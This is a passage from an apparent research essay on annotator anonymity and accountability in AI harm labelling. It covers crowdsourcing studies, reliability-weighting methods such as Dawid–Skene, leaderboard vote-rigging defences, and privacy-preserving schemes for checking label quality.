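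Most hired annotators earn a rate per task or per hour. They have no teammate who loses money if they are lazy and no opponent to beat, so neither explanation applies directly to them. Both workers in a pair also learned about each other. A worker who learns that her partner is called Maria and lives in Brazil may try harder because she now thinks of Maria as a person, not because Maria knows who she is. A researcher could separate these two effects by showing only one member of each pair the other's details.

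Shared pay doesn't always lead to loafing, either. In *CrowdCO-OP*, Fan, Gadiraju and Checco (2020) put Mechanical Turk workers into groups that pooled their earnings and split them in proportion to the time each person had worked. The quality of the work was similar to that under ordinary payment per task, and the researchers saw no free riders. If workers stay diligent even when they could coast on others' work, there may be less loafing for naming annotators to prevent.

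*Working in Pairs* (2018) tests accountability more directly, because some workers expected to explain their answers to someone. Mechanical Turk workers identified a dog's breed from a photo, read a licence plate or transcribed a short recording. Some worked alone. Others first answered on their own, knowing that they would then join a co-worker in a chat room, see each other's answers and explain why they thought their own was right. For these paired workers, the comparison below covers only the answers they gave before the chat.

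| Task | Time per item, working alone | Time per item, expecting a chat | Accuracy before the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog breed | 16.3 seconds | 21.4 seconds | No significant change |
| Licence plate | 23.6 seconds | 26.1 seconds | No significant change |
| Audio recording | 55.9 seconds | 59.9 seconds | Significantly better |

Only the difference in time for dog breeds was statistically significant. Workers spent longer on dog breeds, where their accuracy barely changed, and became more accurate on another task, where they may not have spent longer. A developer who used time per item to measure care would have drawn the wrong conclusion about both tasks.

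The answers in the last column may understate the effect that accountability can have. Workers earned a ten-cent bonus for a correct final answer, which those with a partner gave after the chat. These workers earned no bonus for their first answer and could hope that their partner would correct it.

The chat itself helped much more, improving accuracy on all three tasks. Majority votes on the dog photos were wrong about 20% of the time when workers judged alone and about 10% of the time when they had discussed the photo. The researchers concluded that social pressure was probably not the main reason for the improvement. A developer who needs correct answers about drug doses may gain more from letting annotators talk than from letting them see who is watching, but if the task is to give their own opinions of a joke, talking could replace those opinions.

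Information about co-workers can also have weak or unwelcome effects. In *Workflow Transparency in a Microtask Marketplace*, Kinnaird, Dabbish and Kiesler (2012) used a description, a diagram or both to show workers how their task fitted into a chain of tasks that other people would complete. In the first experiment, this led to a small, marginally significant increase in volunteering. In the second, which used a different task, both volunteering and quality rose significantly. Results were weaker in a third experiment with less experienced workers. No one had to give a name, so the experiments are better evidence about whether workers care who depends on them than about whether they fear being recognised.

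In field experiments by Horton and Zeckhauser (2018), even brief exposure to highly productive peers made workers produce more, but it also made some quit. Evaluating another worker also changed the evaluator's own later output. This is speculation, but if the people who quit are the slow readers who notice a joke's second meaning, the remaining workers could look more productive while giving worse labels.

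### Why paid annotators may stay careful anyway

The students in Lelkes and colleagues' experiments had less at stake than people who label for a living. According to The Psychologist, the researchers cautioned that the same problems might not arise in face-to-face interviews where interviewers promise confidentiality. They worried most about students who fill in questionnaires for course credit, for whom anonymity may "sanction half-hearted survey completion".

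A paid annotator who works under a code isn't anonymous in that way. Fan and colleagues describe how clients on crowdsourcing platforms mix in test questions with known answers, refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and admit only workers whose past acceptance rate is high enough. They also cite a survey of two platforms in which almost 40% of workers said crowd work was their main source of income. Those workers have a strong reason to protect their accounts, whatever name is on them.

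A simple calculation shows how test questions can replace a watching audience. Suppose that a share g of the items are tests, that careful work raises the chance of passing one from p₀ to p₁, and that failing a test costs the annotator L on average, through refused pay or lost projects. If the extra time on each item is worth c to her, careful work pays off when

g(p₁ − p₀)L > c

Suppose reading carefully takes 15 seconds longer and her time is worth $12 an hour, so c is 5 cents. If one item in twenty is a test and care raises her chance of passing from 50% to 95%, the left side is 0.0225 × L. Care is then worthwhile if L, the cost of failing a test, is more than about $2.20. Losing access to a project would usually cost her far more, and the calculation is the same whether or not her name is known.

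The calculation depends on tests with right answers, and many judgements about harm have none. Suppose a developer writes an answer key for disputed jokes anyway. An annotator whose own view matches the key half the time won't improve her score by thinking harder about what she believes. If she can guess the developer's view nine times in ten, she will score higher by guessing, so the test encourages her to put her effort into predicting the developer's answers. A developer could use only obvious cases as tests, but an experienced annotator may learn to recognise them and work carefully only on those.

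Badly designed checks can also penalize careful workers. Fan and colleagues point out that some attention checks are so confusing that honest workers fail them. In their experiment, workers sometimes missed a check although the rest of their work was good. A client on Mechanical Turk can refuse to pay for work and still keep the data. Workers also protect their acceptance rate by choosing easy, familiar tasks. An annotator who did this might choose posts that contain obvious slurs and avoid ambiguous posts about religion, where the developer has more need of careful labels.

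Developers can also improve anonymous work before it starts. In *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies for Obtaining Quality Data*, Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert (2015) collected 68,000 annotations from Mechanical Turk workers on four tasks, from estimating the number of people in a picture to rating the credibility of tweets. Screening workers for the right aptitude and training them improved quality substantially, even though the workers remained anonymous. Mitra, Hutto and Gilbert repeat a common worry that anonymity and a lack of accountability tempt workers to trade quality for speed, but their results suggest that some work that looks careless may come from confusion, which identifying the workers would not fix.

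The credibility task is the most similar to judging harm, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a tweet is believable. Mitra and colleagues checked annotations against an expert's answer and, separately, against the most common answer. The improvement held on both measures, but neither shows whether annotators reported their own views.

Financial incentives raise the same difficulty. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* describes a Mechanical Turk experiment in which workers answered most accurately when their pay depended on how well they predicted other workers' answers. This seems a good way to make anonymous annotators concentrate on a question of fact, but on a disputed joke it would reward those in the minority for reporting the majority's opinion.

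### Double-blind reviews between crowd workers

Whiting, Gamage and colleagues (2016), in *Crowd Guilds*, tested whether crowd workers could hold one another to account without knowing who anyone was. They took the idea from medieval guilds, which certified the quality of their own members. Their system worked as follows:

1. The software picked a random sample of each worker's completed tasks and removed the worker's identity.
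2. A worker one level higher in the guild, if there was one, rated the work on a four-point scale and suggested improvements. Neither person knew who the other was.
3. The average of ten recent reviews determined whether the worker moved up, moved down or stayed at the same level. The platform recommended higher pay for higher levels.
4. Other members reviewed a sample of the reviews, so a careless or unfair reviewer could also lose standing.

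Workers didn't know which tasks the software would pick, so they couldn't save their effort for those.

The researchers recruited 300 people from Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned them to a guild or a control group for two weeks. Workers in the control group also reviewed one another's work, but their ratings didn't affect anyone's level, and the workers being rated never saw the ratings. The researchers used tasks with known answers to measure each worker's accuracy.

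Guild members did their own tasks somewhat more accurately than the control group, but the difference could have been chance (p = .07). The effect on their reviews was clearer. Guild reviewers gave an average rating of 2.5 out of 4, compared with 3.0 in the control group, where reviewers were more generous to everyone. Guild ratings also correlated more strongly with workers' true accuracy (.36 versus .18).

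The correlation was statistically significant in the guild but not in the control group, which doesn't establish that the two correlations differ. Even if all 300 workers had been included and split evenly between the groups, a standard test of the gap between .36 and .18 would give a p-value of about .09. The difference in generosity is much harder to attribute to chance.

Reviewing a stranger's work is fairly close to annotation, since the reviewer reads and scores something another party produced. Reviewers in both groups were anonymous to the people they reviewed, so a difference in anonymity can't explain why one group was more discerning. Whiting and colleagues think reviewers took ratings more seriously when they affected somebody's level. If that's right, anonymous annotators might be more careful if the developer showed them what their labels changed, such as a correction made after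 they marked an answer dangerous.

The experiment didn't include reviews under real names, so it can't show whether names would have improved the ratings further. Inflated ratings elsewhere suggest they might not have. In *Boomerang*, Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues attribute the high scores that most workers and clients receive on crowdsourcing platforms to social pressure to avoid negative feedback. They propose making each rating affect the person who gave it. For instance, a client who praises a careless worker could end up with more of that worker's submissions. A chatbot's users might have a similar reason to rate its answers honestly if their ratings shaped the answers they got later. This incentive would be much weaker for hired annotators, who rarely have to use the outputs they judge.

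Whiting and colleagues also found that the acceptance rates Mechanical Turk normally shows to clients did not predict workers' accuracy. The rates don't seem to separate careful workers from careless ones, which weakens the argument that existing checks already keep annotators careful. Workers may still try hard because they fear for their acceptance rates.

Not all guild members liked the system. Their reviews were shorter and blunter than those in the control group, and one worker suspected that reviewers were "overly judgmental" to prove that they deserved their own level. If such a reviewer checked harm labels, she couldn't hold a grudge against an annotator she couldn't identify, but she could still mark down every label she disagreed with. An annotator with unusual opinions would then fall to a lower level and earn less, even if she were anonymous.

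### Checking the label without exposing the person

An annotator is accountable for a label if someone may check it and the result has consequences for the annotator. An annotator is exposed if someone can connect the label to their real identity. The two often occur together, but a developer can arrange either without the other.

| | Someone checks the label | Nobody checks the label |
|---|---|---|
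| The audience knows who gave it | An employee whose manager reads her labels | A user whose flags appear under her name but have no consequences |
| The audience doesn't know who gave it | A guild member whose work goes to a blind reviewer | A student who fills in an anonymous questionnaire |

Lelkes and colleagues compared people who gave their names with people who could never be asked about their answers. The named participants probably felt both more exposed and more accountable, so the experiments can't show which of the two made them more careful. Developers who want careful work from annotators with something to hide need evidence about people who are accountable but not exposed. Twitter's volunteers were roughly in that position after the company gave them aliases and displayed ratings of their past notes, and the quality of their notes rose.

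Annotators whose work is checked through coded accounts can still feel pressure to conform, as the Mechanical Turk workers who feared rejection did. That pressure depends largely on what the check covers. A developer can test whether an annotator read the text, without penalising her for her verdict, by asking which medicine a chatbot recommended or which group a joke was about. This sets only a minimum standard, because an annotator could pass the check and still give the harm question little thought.

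Annotators might think harder if they expect to discuss their labels, as people did in the policy experiment by Tetlock and colleagues when they wrote down their thoughts first and didn't know the listener's views. Those participants had signed their names, but the workers in *Working in Pairs* needed only a chat room to explain their answers to a co-worker. A developer could tell annotators identified by codes that they may have to explain a few randomly chosen labels to someone whose views they don't know. It should probably also ask them to write down their reasons before they choose a label.

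## What is lost when labels cannot be linked to a person

A developer can check annotators' work without learning their names, because a code links all the labels given by the same person. If annotator A22 misses an obvious slur, the developer can review the forty other posts she judged that day. Without the code, the developer couldn't pick out those forty posts from the thousands that were labelled.

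Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) used the link this way in *PrivacyAlign*. They recruited annotators through Prolific to compare two messages drafted by an AI agent, mark whether each leaked private information, and explain their choice. A language model screened the explanations, and the researchers reviewed anyone whose explanations it often flagged. If they confirmed that the work was poor, they deleted everything that person had submitted. The finished dataset has 3,516 annotations from 599 people, or about six each. If someone had written nonsense for three items and passable explanations for the other three, the researchers could have deleted only the obvious nonsense with unlinkable labels.

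### Working out who is reliable

Codes also let a developer learn whose labels deserve more weight, even if it has no answer key. The classic method comes from a 1979 paper by the statisticians Dawid and Skene. It treats both the true labels and the annotators' reliability as unknown, and uses a guess about one to improve the guess about the other:

1. **Guess the true labels.** If two of three annotators call a post harmful, start with a probability of two thirds that it is.
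2. **Estimate each annotator's error rates.** Compare her labels with the current guesses, across everything she has labelled.
3. **Reweight.** Recalculate the probability for each post, giving more weight to annotators who seem reliable.
4. **Repeat.** Go back to the error rates with the improved guesses, and continue until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, each annotator has a single accuracy p, and her vote gets a weight equal to the log-odds of her being right:

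weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

An annotator who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one who guesses gets zero. Someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so her votes count as evidence for the opposite label.

Suppose three annotators, Ana, Ben and Cal, judge the same posts, though the developer would see only codes instead of names. Ana's accuracy is 0.9, Ben's and Cal's are each 0.6, and their mistakes are independent.

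| Who is right about a post | How often | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 32.4% | Right | Right |
| Ana and one of the others | 43.2% | Right | Right |
| Ben and Cal, but not Ana | 3.6% | Right | Wrong |
| Only Ana | 14.4% | Wrong | Right |
| Only Ben or only Cal | 4.8% | Wrong | Wrong |
| Nobody | 1.6% | Wrong | Wrong |
| **Total right** | | **79.2%** | **90.0%** |

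Ben and Cal have a combined weight of 0.81, so they cannot outvote Ana. Six annotators like Ben would have to agree to overrule her. If she calls a post harmful and the other two call it harmless, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5), or four to one, that the post is harmful.

It may seem odd that anyone could discover Ana's accuracy without knowing the right answers. The evidence is in how often each pair agrees. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of posts and with Cal on 58%, but Ben and Cal agree with each other on only 52%. If the annotators are equally accurate on harmful and harmless posts, each pair satisfies

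2 × (agreement rate) − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)

The three pairs give 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. If the annotators are right more often than wrong, the only accuracies that fit these values are 0.9 for Ana and 0.6 for each of the others. With enough posts, the Dawid–Skene procedure reaches the same accuracies. Its first estimates are 0.72 for Ana and 0.70 for the others, and the gap widens slowly over many rounds.

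None of this is possible with unlinkable labels. The developer would know that two people called a post harmless and one called it harmful, but not that Ana was the one who called it harmful, or that she was also outvoted on yesterday's posts. It couldn't calculate how often any two annotators agree, so it would have to count every vote equally and accept 79.2%, unless a cryptographic protocol linked the labels without revealing the links to anyone.

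The gain also depends on how many posts each person labels. Ben and Cal agreed on 52% of their 100 shared posts, which is barely above the 50% expected by chance, and a sample that small has a sampling error of about five points. An accuracy estimated from 20 posts can easily be ten points off. A developer that hires thousands of people for a few minutes each would therefore lose less by dropping the codes than one that keeps a small team for months.

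The full method gives each annotator two error rates, one for harmful posts and one for harmless ones. This helps with annotators who are cautious rather than careless. Suppose an annotator marks 95% of harmful posts as harmful, but also 60% of harmless ones. Her "harmful" label raises the odds that a post is harmful by a factor of only 0.95 / 0.60, or about 1.6, while her "harmless" label lowers them by a factor of 0.40 / 0.05, or 8. If the developer can link her labels, it can make good use of her rare "harmless" labels without retraining her.

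### Reliability in comparisons

The same idea works when annotators choose between two answers. Liu and colleagues describe a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that adds a reliability parameter, β, for each annotator:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose answer A is better by one point. An annotator with β = 2 chooses it 88% of the time, one with β = 1 chooses it 73% of the time, and one with β = 0 chooses at random. The ordinary formula is the special case in which every annotator has β = 1.

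Ignoring these differences distorts the scores. For example, a polite answer might be one point better than a rude one and three points better than a set of dangerous instructions. If half the annotators have a β of 2 and the other half click at random, together they will prefer the polite answer to the rude one 69% of the time and to the dangerous instructions 75% of the time. The ordinary formula turns these shares into gaps of 0.80 and 1.09. The ranking is right, but the dangerous instructions look only slightly worse than the rude answer. With annotator codes, the developer could see that half the annotators split evenly on everything, and could recover the true 1:3 ratio between the gaps.

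A developer can also use β to decide whom to ask next. Under this formula, when two answers are half a point apart, one label from an annotator with a β of 2 gives about 13 times as much information about the gap as one from an annotator with a β of 0.5. To act on this, the developer has to be able to send more work to the annotator with the higher β, so the link between labels and people must exist while the project is running, not just in the finished file.

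Liu and colleagues point out that a single β for all contexts can be too simple, since someone may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others. The retired head of a diabetes clinic might have a high β for prompts about insulin and a low one for prompts about teenage slang. Some newer models let reliability vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. These models need more labels from each annotator or more facts about them, and either would make them easier to identify.

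### When disagreement looks like error

Dawid and Skene's method estimates each annotator's accuracy without a set of known correct answers. It finds the annotators who agree with one another and treats their shared answers as correct. This is usually reasonable for a question about a drug dose, but when the question is about a joke about a minority, an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the others can get a low accuracy score.

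For example, members of a small religious group in a workforce might agree with everyone else on most posts but see more harm in jokes about their own religion. The method might estimate their accuracy at 75% and everyone else's at 95%, which gives them weights of 1.10 and 2.94. Suppose two members of the group and one outsider call a new joke about the religion harmful, and two outsiders call it harmless. A simple majority vote would class the joke as harmful. The weighted vote would be 5.14 for harmful and 5.89 for harmless, so the joke would be classed as harmless.

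*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) argues that majority votes already tend to hide the opinions of the people a text targets, because they may be a small fraction of the annotators. It argues that those opinions deserve special attention, since the targeted group would suffer the harm and probably knows most about it. Learned weights can hide those opinions even more.

Something similar could happen if annotators change their answers because they feel watched. Suppose most of a team marks whatever the reviewer seems to want, while one person marks what she believes. Because the others agree with one another, the method rates them as accurate and gives her answers less weight. The developer removed names to encourage honest answers, but the codes that replaced them would let the method discount those answers.

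Removing the codes wouldn't protect the minority either. Its members would still be outvoted most of the time, and the developer couldn't see why. With codes, the developer could see that two annotators disagree with their colleagues only about jokes on one religion, which suggests a point of view, while another disagrees at random on all topics, which suggests carelessness.

### Checking annotators against themselves

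Another way to judge annotators is to compare their answers with their own earlier ones, which avoids penalizing them just for disagreeing with the majority. Using this approach, Ghafouri and colleagues found that one person in PRISM had rated the same polite reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They also found inconsistencies in PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts contained the same request in different words, and annotators' ratings of the two versions differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. If the labels had been unlinkable, these inconsistencies would have looked like ordinary disagreement between different people.

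To compare whole annotators, the researchers needed a measure that worked without repeated items. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and kept a theme label only when three language models agreed on it. For each annotator who had rated at least five prompts on a theme, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

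Each random set had the same number of prompts as the theme. A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings of self-harm prompts vary as much as ratings picked at random from all her work. Suppose the random sets have an average variance of 1,000. An annotator who rates five self-harm prompts 75, 80, 80, 85 and 90 has a variance of 26 and a ratio of 0.03. One who rates them 10, 20, 50, 90 and 100 has a variance of 1,304 and a ratio of 1.3. Dividing by the average variance of each annotator's own random sets avoids penalising people for using more of the scale.

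The researchers used this ratio to choose which annotators to drop, and they reported that 18.6% of majority harm verdicts changed and mean ratings moved by over 13 points. Both figures may overstate the effect of dropping annotators. The rating figure, 13.19 points, is the gap between the more consistent half of annotators and the less consistent half. If the halves are equal in size, dropping the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points. To measure changes in verdicts, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took a majority vote. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% may combine the two counts. If so, removing the less consistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts, which is still a lot for a data-cleaning step.

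The more inconsistent annotators also tended to give prompts lower harm ratings on average, with a strong correlation of −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that the errors don't cancel out and that ordinary averages give too much weight to unstable, permissive judgements.

But the measure may partly reflect real differences between prompts, because prompts on the same theme can differ a lot in how harmful they are. An annotator who rates a request for advice on avoiding self-injury at 10 and a request for methods at 90 will have a high variance within the theme, while one who gives 85 to anything that mentions self-injury will have a low variance. The first annotator read more closely but looks less consistent. Her average rating is also lower, so close reading could explain some of the correlation with permissiveness. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers expect annotators to rate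 a prompt as less harmful when it states a protective purpose.

It is therefore hard to say whether the filter removed noise or a viewpoint. Annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained very little of the inconsistency, which suggests that the filter didn't remove any particular social group, but that analysis included only 97 people and could have missed small effects. The filter did remove many of the more permissive judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that filtering can discard valid answers, and suggest giving doubtful labels less weight instead. They leave open whether either approach produces a better reward model.

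Repeating items is a cleaner test because both copies are equally harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing annotators 5–8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. At those rates, a code has to link about 190 to 400 of one person's labels to allow a good estimate of her consistency. Linking that many is enough to expose her in other ways, since a classifier could tell four annotators apart almost every time from only 50 linked explanations.

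### Using group details in place of codes

A developer that wants to avoid codes could instead attach a few facts about the annotator to each label. Fleisig and colleagues tried to predict how individuals would rate the offensiveness of comments on a scale from 0 to 4. They used ratings from people who had each judged 20 comments and answered questions about their background and online experiences.

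| What the model received | Average error |
|---|---|
| The comment alone | 0.88 |
| The comment and an annotator code | 0.92 |
| The comment and demographics | 0.79 |
| The comment, demographics and survey answers | 0.69 |
| All of these and an annotator code | 0.74 |

Codes made the language model's predictions worse. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't do much with an arbitrary number but could connect a description such as "55–64 year old" with what it had learned from other text. Twenty ratings per person is also very little to learn from. Codes could still be useful to a different kind of model.

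The survey answers are not a very private substitute, though. The original data had no codes, so the researchers gave one to each distinct set of answers. Fewer than 9% of these sets belonged to more than one annotator. For nearly everyone else, the answers worked as a code that anyone with the file could use to link a person's 20 ratings.

*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) used a model with a separate part for each of 5,002 annotators from the same source, trained only on that person's labels. Adding parts shared by people of the same gender, age, education or sexual orientation did not significantly improve the model, and assigning people to groups at random worked about as well. The title refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of their group.

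These findings are compatible. Group details helped when the model had no other information about the annotator, and added nothing measurable when it already had that annotator's labels. But Orlikowski and colleagues didn't test a model that had group details and no individual labels, so their experiment can't show how much of the loss from unlinkable labels group details would recover. That amount probably also depends on the material. Their data covered toxicity in general, and they expect group membership to matter more for comments that attack the groups in question.

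### Learning different preferences from an anonymous crowd

Linked labels also help a developer see that annotators want different things. If half of them want blunt medical advice and half want cautious advice, a single reward model will favor something in between. With annotator codes, the developer can see that the same people repeatedly choose blunt advice. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) presents a method intended to find such patterns without records of who made which choice.

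Annotators compare recordings of a simulated robot or vehicle. The method turns each recording into a vector and, for every comparison, subtracts the rejected vector from the preferred one. The difference points towards whatever that annotator liked. If some people want the robot to open a microwave and others want it to move a kettle, the differences will tend to lie along two different lines, even if the comparisons are anonymous. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the main lines. A new user then makes some comparisons of her own, and the method uses them to work out how much each line matters to her.

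Kalra and colleagues also built a version that uses the annotators' identities while learning the vectors. It pulls together recordings that the same person preferred and pushes apart those that different people preferred. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted a new user's choices, and gives the same figure for a conventional reward model, which is built on the assumption that everyone wants the same thing.

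| Simulated task | One reward model for all | Without identities | With identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a highway | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching for targets | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen, two possible jobs | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Kitchen, three possible jobs | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen, four possible jobs | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

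On the reaching task, identities made no real difference. On humanoid movement, knowing them added about ten points, and the anonymous version barely beat the model that ignored differences. Knowing identities wasn't enough by itself. VPL, an older method that relies on them, predicted choices less accurately than the anonymous version on all six tasks.

Anonymity did much more damage when the researchers trained robots to act on the predictions. In the kitchen with two jobs, the robot did what the user wanted 83% of the time with identities and 33% without them. With four jobs, the rates were 66% and 5%, even though prediction accuracy had differed by only about six points. Results varied widely between users and runs, but gaps this large are hard to dismiss. A robot in training repeats whatever earns a high score, so it can learn to exploit the few situations that the reward model scores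 wrongly. A comparison of linked and unlinked harm labels could therefore greatly understate the loss if it measured only how well the reward model predicts held-out choices.

These were simulated control tasks in which each user cared about a single objective, such as reaching the left-hand target. Opinions about harm are unlikely to divide so clearly. The simulation also leaves out any benefit of anonymity, because identifying these users couldn't have made them less candid. Its results therefore indicate only what a developer might lose by discarding identities.

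The method also doesn't make everyone anonymous, because a new user has to supply a linked set of her own answers (30 in some experiments) before the system can adapt to her. This approach could suit an assistant that uses data from an anonymous crowd to help learn its owner's taste. It is less useful for setting one standard of harm for all users, since the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each preference the method finds.

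### Repeat voting

The annotators discussed so far were careless, unusual or inconsistent, but all of them were trying to do the job or at least get paid for it. Someone who wants to influence the result can vote many times, and this is very hard to notice when votes cannot be linked.

The best recent evidence comes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a public site where visitors type a prompt and pick the better of two unnamed models' answers. The site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking. AI companies follow the ranking, so some people have a motive to cheat. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) simulated such cheating offline, in cooperation with the site. It found that, without defences, a determined person who could guess which model had written an answer could shift the ranking with a fairly small number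 of dishonest votes. The site already had some defences, and its operators said at the time that they knew of no real attempts.

One of the proposed defences depends on each voter's history. The site estimates how likely an honest visitor would be to cast a given series of votes, and investigates if the probability is very low. Suppose that honest visitors prefer a certain model half the time. A single vote for it is not suspicious, but the chance that an honest visitor would vote for it 20 times out of 20 is about one in a million. If the site can't link those votes to the same account, it can't detect the pattern, because each vote looks ordinary on its own.

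Arena has since adopted a similar check. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), on 17 September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns, to exclude people who vote arbitrarily instead of by quality. To detect these patterns, the site has to know which votes came from the same user, but it doesn't need the user's name.

Checking vote histories doesn't catch every cheat. A patient one can vote like an ordinary visitor most of the time, and *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) also concludes that thorough defence is difficult. The check can also flag honest users, because it assumes that they broadly share the same preferences. A visitor who nearly always prefers the most permissive model because she strongly dislikes refusals could look like a cheat. The site would then discard her votes for much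 the same reason that Dawid and Skene's method gives a minority less weight.

A cheat can also open more accounts. If a site allows each account 20 votes, casting 1,000 votes takes 50 accounts, so the attack is expensive only if accounts are hard to get. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* therefore recommends that users log in with something like an email address, a phone number or a social media profile. Honest users usually have one of these already, so logging in costs them little. But the paper warns that people may use the site differently once they no longer feel anonymous. It does not measure this effect, which could be larger on prompts about sex, drugs or politics than on requests for help with code.

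The public doesn't need the links that the site uses for its own checks. Arena (2026) releases part of its data after removing personal and sensitive details, and says that anyone can use it to audit the ranking. If the released votes carry no voter codes, an outsider can recompute the scores but can't check whether one person voted hundreds of times. The outsider has to trust that the site has checked, which makes the audit weaker but safer for the voters.

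Labelling companies face a form of repeat voting when one person works through several bought accounts. Using codes alone can make the problem worse. Suppose Ben and Cal are the same person, who gives the same answer from both accounts and is right 60% of the time. The two accounts now agree on every post, and each agrees with Ana on 58%. The equation for pairs then gives Ben and Cal an accuracy of 100% and Ana 58%. Every verdict follows the person with two accounts, and the developer mistakes Ana for the poor annotator. The method works without names only if each code belongs to a different person, which companies usually ensure by asking for a face and a passport.

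## Methods that hide annotators and keep quality checks

One company can verify annotators' identities while another reads their labels. For example, a labelling company could keep names, documents and bank details, while the developer keeps labels under codes such as A22. The developer could still check A22's work and ask the labelling company to stop sending that annotator tasks.

Separated records like these hide the annotator's name from the developer and her labels from the labelling company. Hiding the labels is harder, because labelling companies often host the tasks, review the answers and handle complaints. A company that only paid annotators could receive only a count of accepted tasks for each code. But an annotator who thought the developer had rejected her work unfairly would then have to show the company her labels or give up the money.

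Separation is cheap, but it fails if a thief breaks into both organisations or a court orders both to hand over their files.

### A new code for each project

If an annotator keeps the same code, the labels under it reveal more about them as they accumulate. *AVeCQ* (Damle, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical client, Alice, who asks workers about their race in one task. She can then exclude a worker, Bob, from her later tasks because of his race alone, even if she knows him only by an alias. A labelling company could prevent this by giving every annotator a new code for each project. The developer then couldn't easily connect an annotator's labels on religion in March with their labels on immigration in June.

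Giving annotators a new code for each project shortens the record the developer can use to judge their work. If an annotator is right 90% of the time and gives 50 labels in each of eight projects, an estimate of her accuracy from all 400 labels has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, while an estimate from one project has a standard error of about 4.2. Someone dropped for careless work could also start the next project with no record of it, unless the company kept track.

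The company could pass on each annotator's past accuracy with the new code. But if only one person has a score of 93.7%, the score identifies that person just as the old code did. A rough band such as "above 90%" reveals less.

### Proving a good record without showing it

AVeCQ is a crowdsourcing system that reveals only whether a worker's score is high enough. It works roughly as follows:

1. A registration authority checks each worker's identity and issues a certificate, so that nobody can take part as several people.
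2. Each worker has a quality score inside a cryptographic "commitment", which is like a sealed envelope. Nobody else can read the number, and the worker can't change it.
3. To join a task, the worker makes a copy of the envelope that nobody can match to the original. She adds a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces others that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Here the statement is that the envelope holds her valid score and that the score is above the client's minimum.
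4. After the task, the client raises or lowers the score without opening the envelope, and proves to the worker that it followed the published rules.
5. Each envelope works only once. A worker whose score has fallen may want to go back to an older, better one, but other participants can detect the reuse, and it breaks her anonymity.

The client sees the answers, but not the worker's identity, other work or exact score. The authority knows who has registered, but the design prevents it from using this knowledge to work out who did which task.

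These calculations take time. The whole process took less than eight minutes on a yes/no image-labelling task with 39 workers. Damle and colleagues compare this with an earlier anonymous system that had no quality scores and needed up to two hours for 11 workers. Eight minutes is acceptable for a batch of labels, but not for each comparison in a project with hundreds of thousands of them.

The developer also loses some of the checks that lasting codes allow. If an annotator writes nonsense in one task, the developer can lower her score but can't find and delete her work in earlier tasks. The developer can't use the Dawid–Skene method to estimate her accuracy across tasks either. Annotators under AVeCQ still face pressure to conform if the rules lower a score whenever an answer differs from the majority's.

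### Estimating accuracy without seeing labels

A developer can also run the Dawid–Skene method without collecting anyone's labels. Kajino, Arai and Kashima (2014), in *Preserving worker privacy in crowdsourcing*, do this by splitting the calculation between the client and the workers:

1. The client publishes its current estimate of the probability that each post is harmful.
2. Each worker compares these estimates with her own labels and calculates her own error rates.
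3. For each post, each worker turns her label into a number that is larger if she is more reliable. The group adds up the numbers without revealing them.
4. The client uses the totals to update its estimates, and the process repeats.

Step 3 requires a secure sum. The votes of Ana, Ben and Cal have weights of about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Ana calls a post harmful and the others call it harmless, so their secret numbers are 2.2, −0.4 and −0.4. In a simple version of the method, each person splits their number into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one part and sends one to each of the other two.

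| | Part for Ana | Part for Ben | Part for Cal | Secret number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Ana | 5.1 | −4.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| From Ben | −2.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| From Cal | 3.0 | 2.6 | −6.0 | −0.4 |
| **Sum that each person announces** | **5.8** | **−0.5** | **−3.9** | **1.4** |

The announced sums add up to 1.4, which gives odds of about four to one, the same as when the developer could see every label. This time the developer doesn't learn that Ana disagreed with the others. Ben and Cal can find out only by sharing their numbers and subtracting them from the total, so each post needs more than a handful of annotators.

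Kajino, Arai and Kashima also extend the method to ratings, such as a five-point harm scale. The group adds up the weighted ratings and the weights separately, and the client divides the first total by the second.

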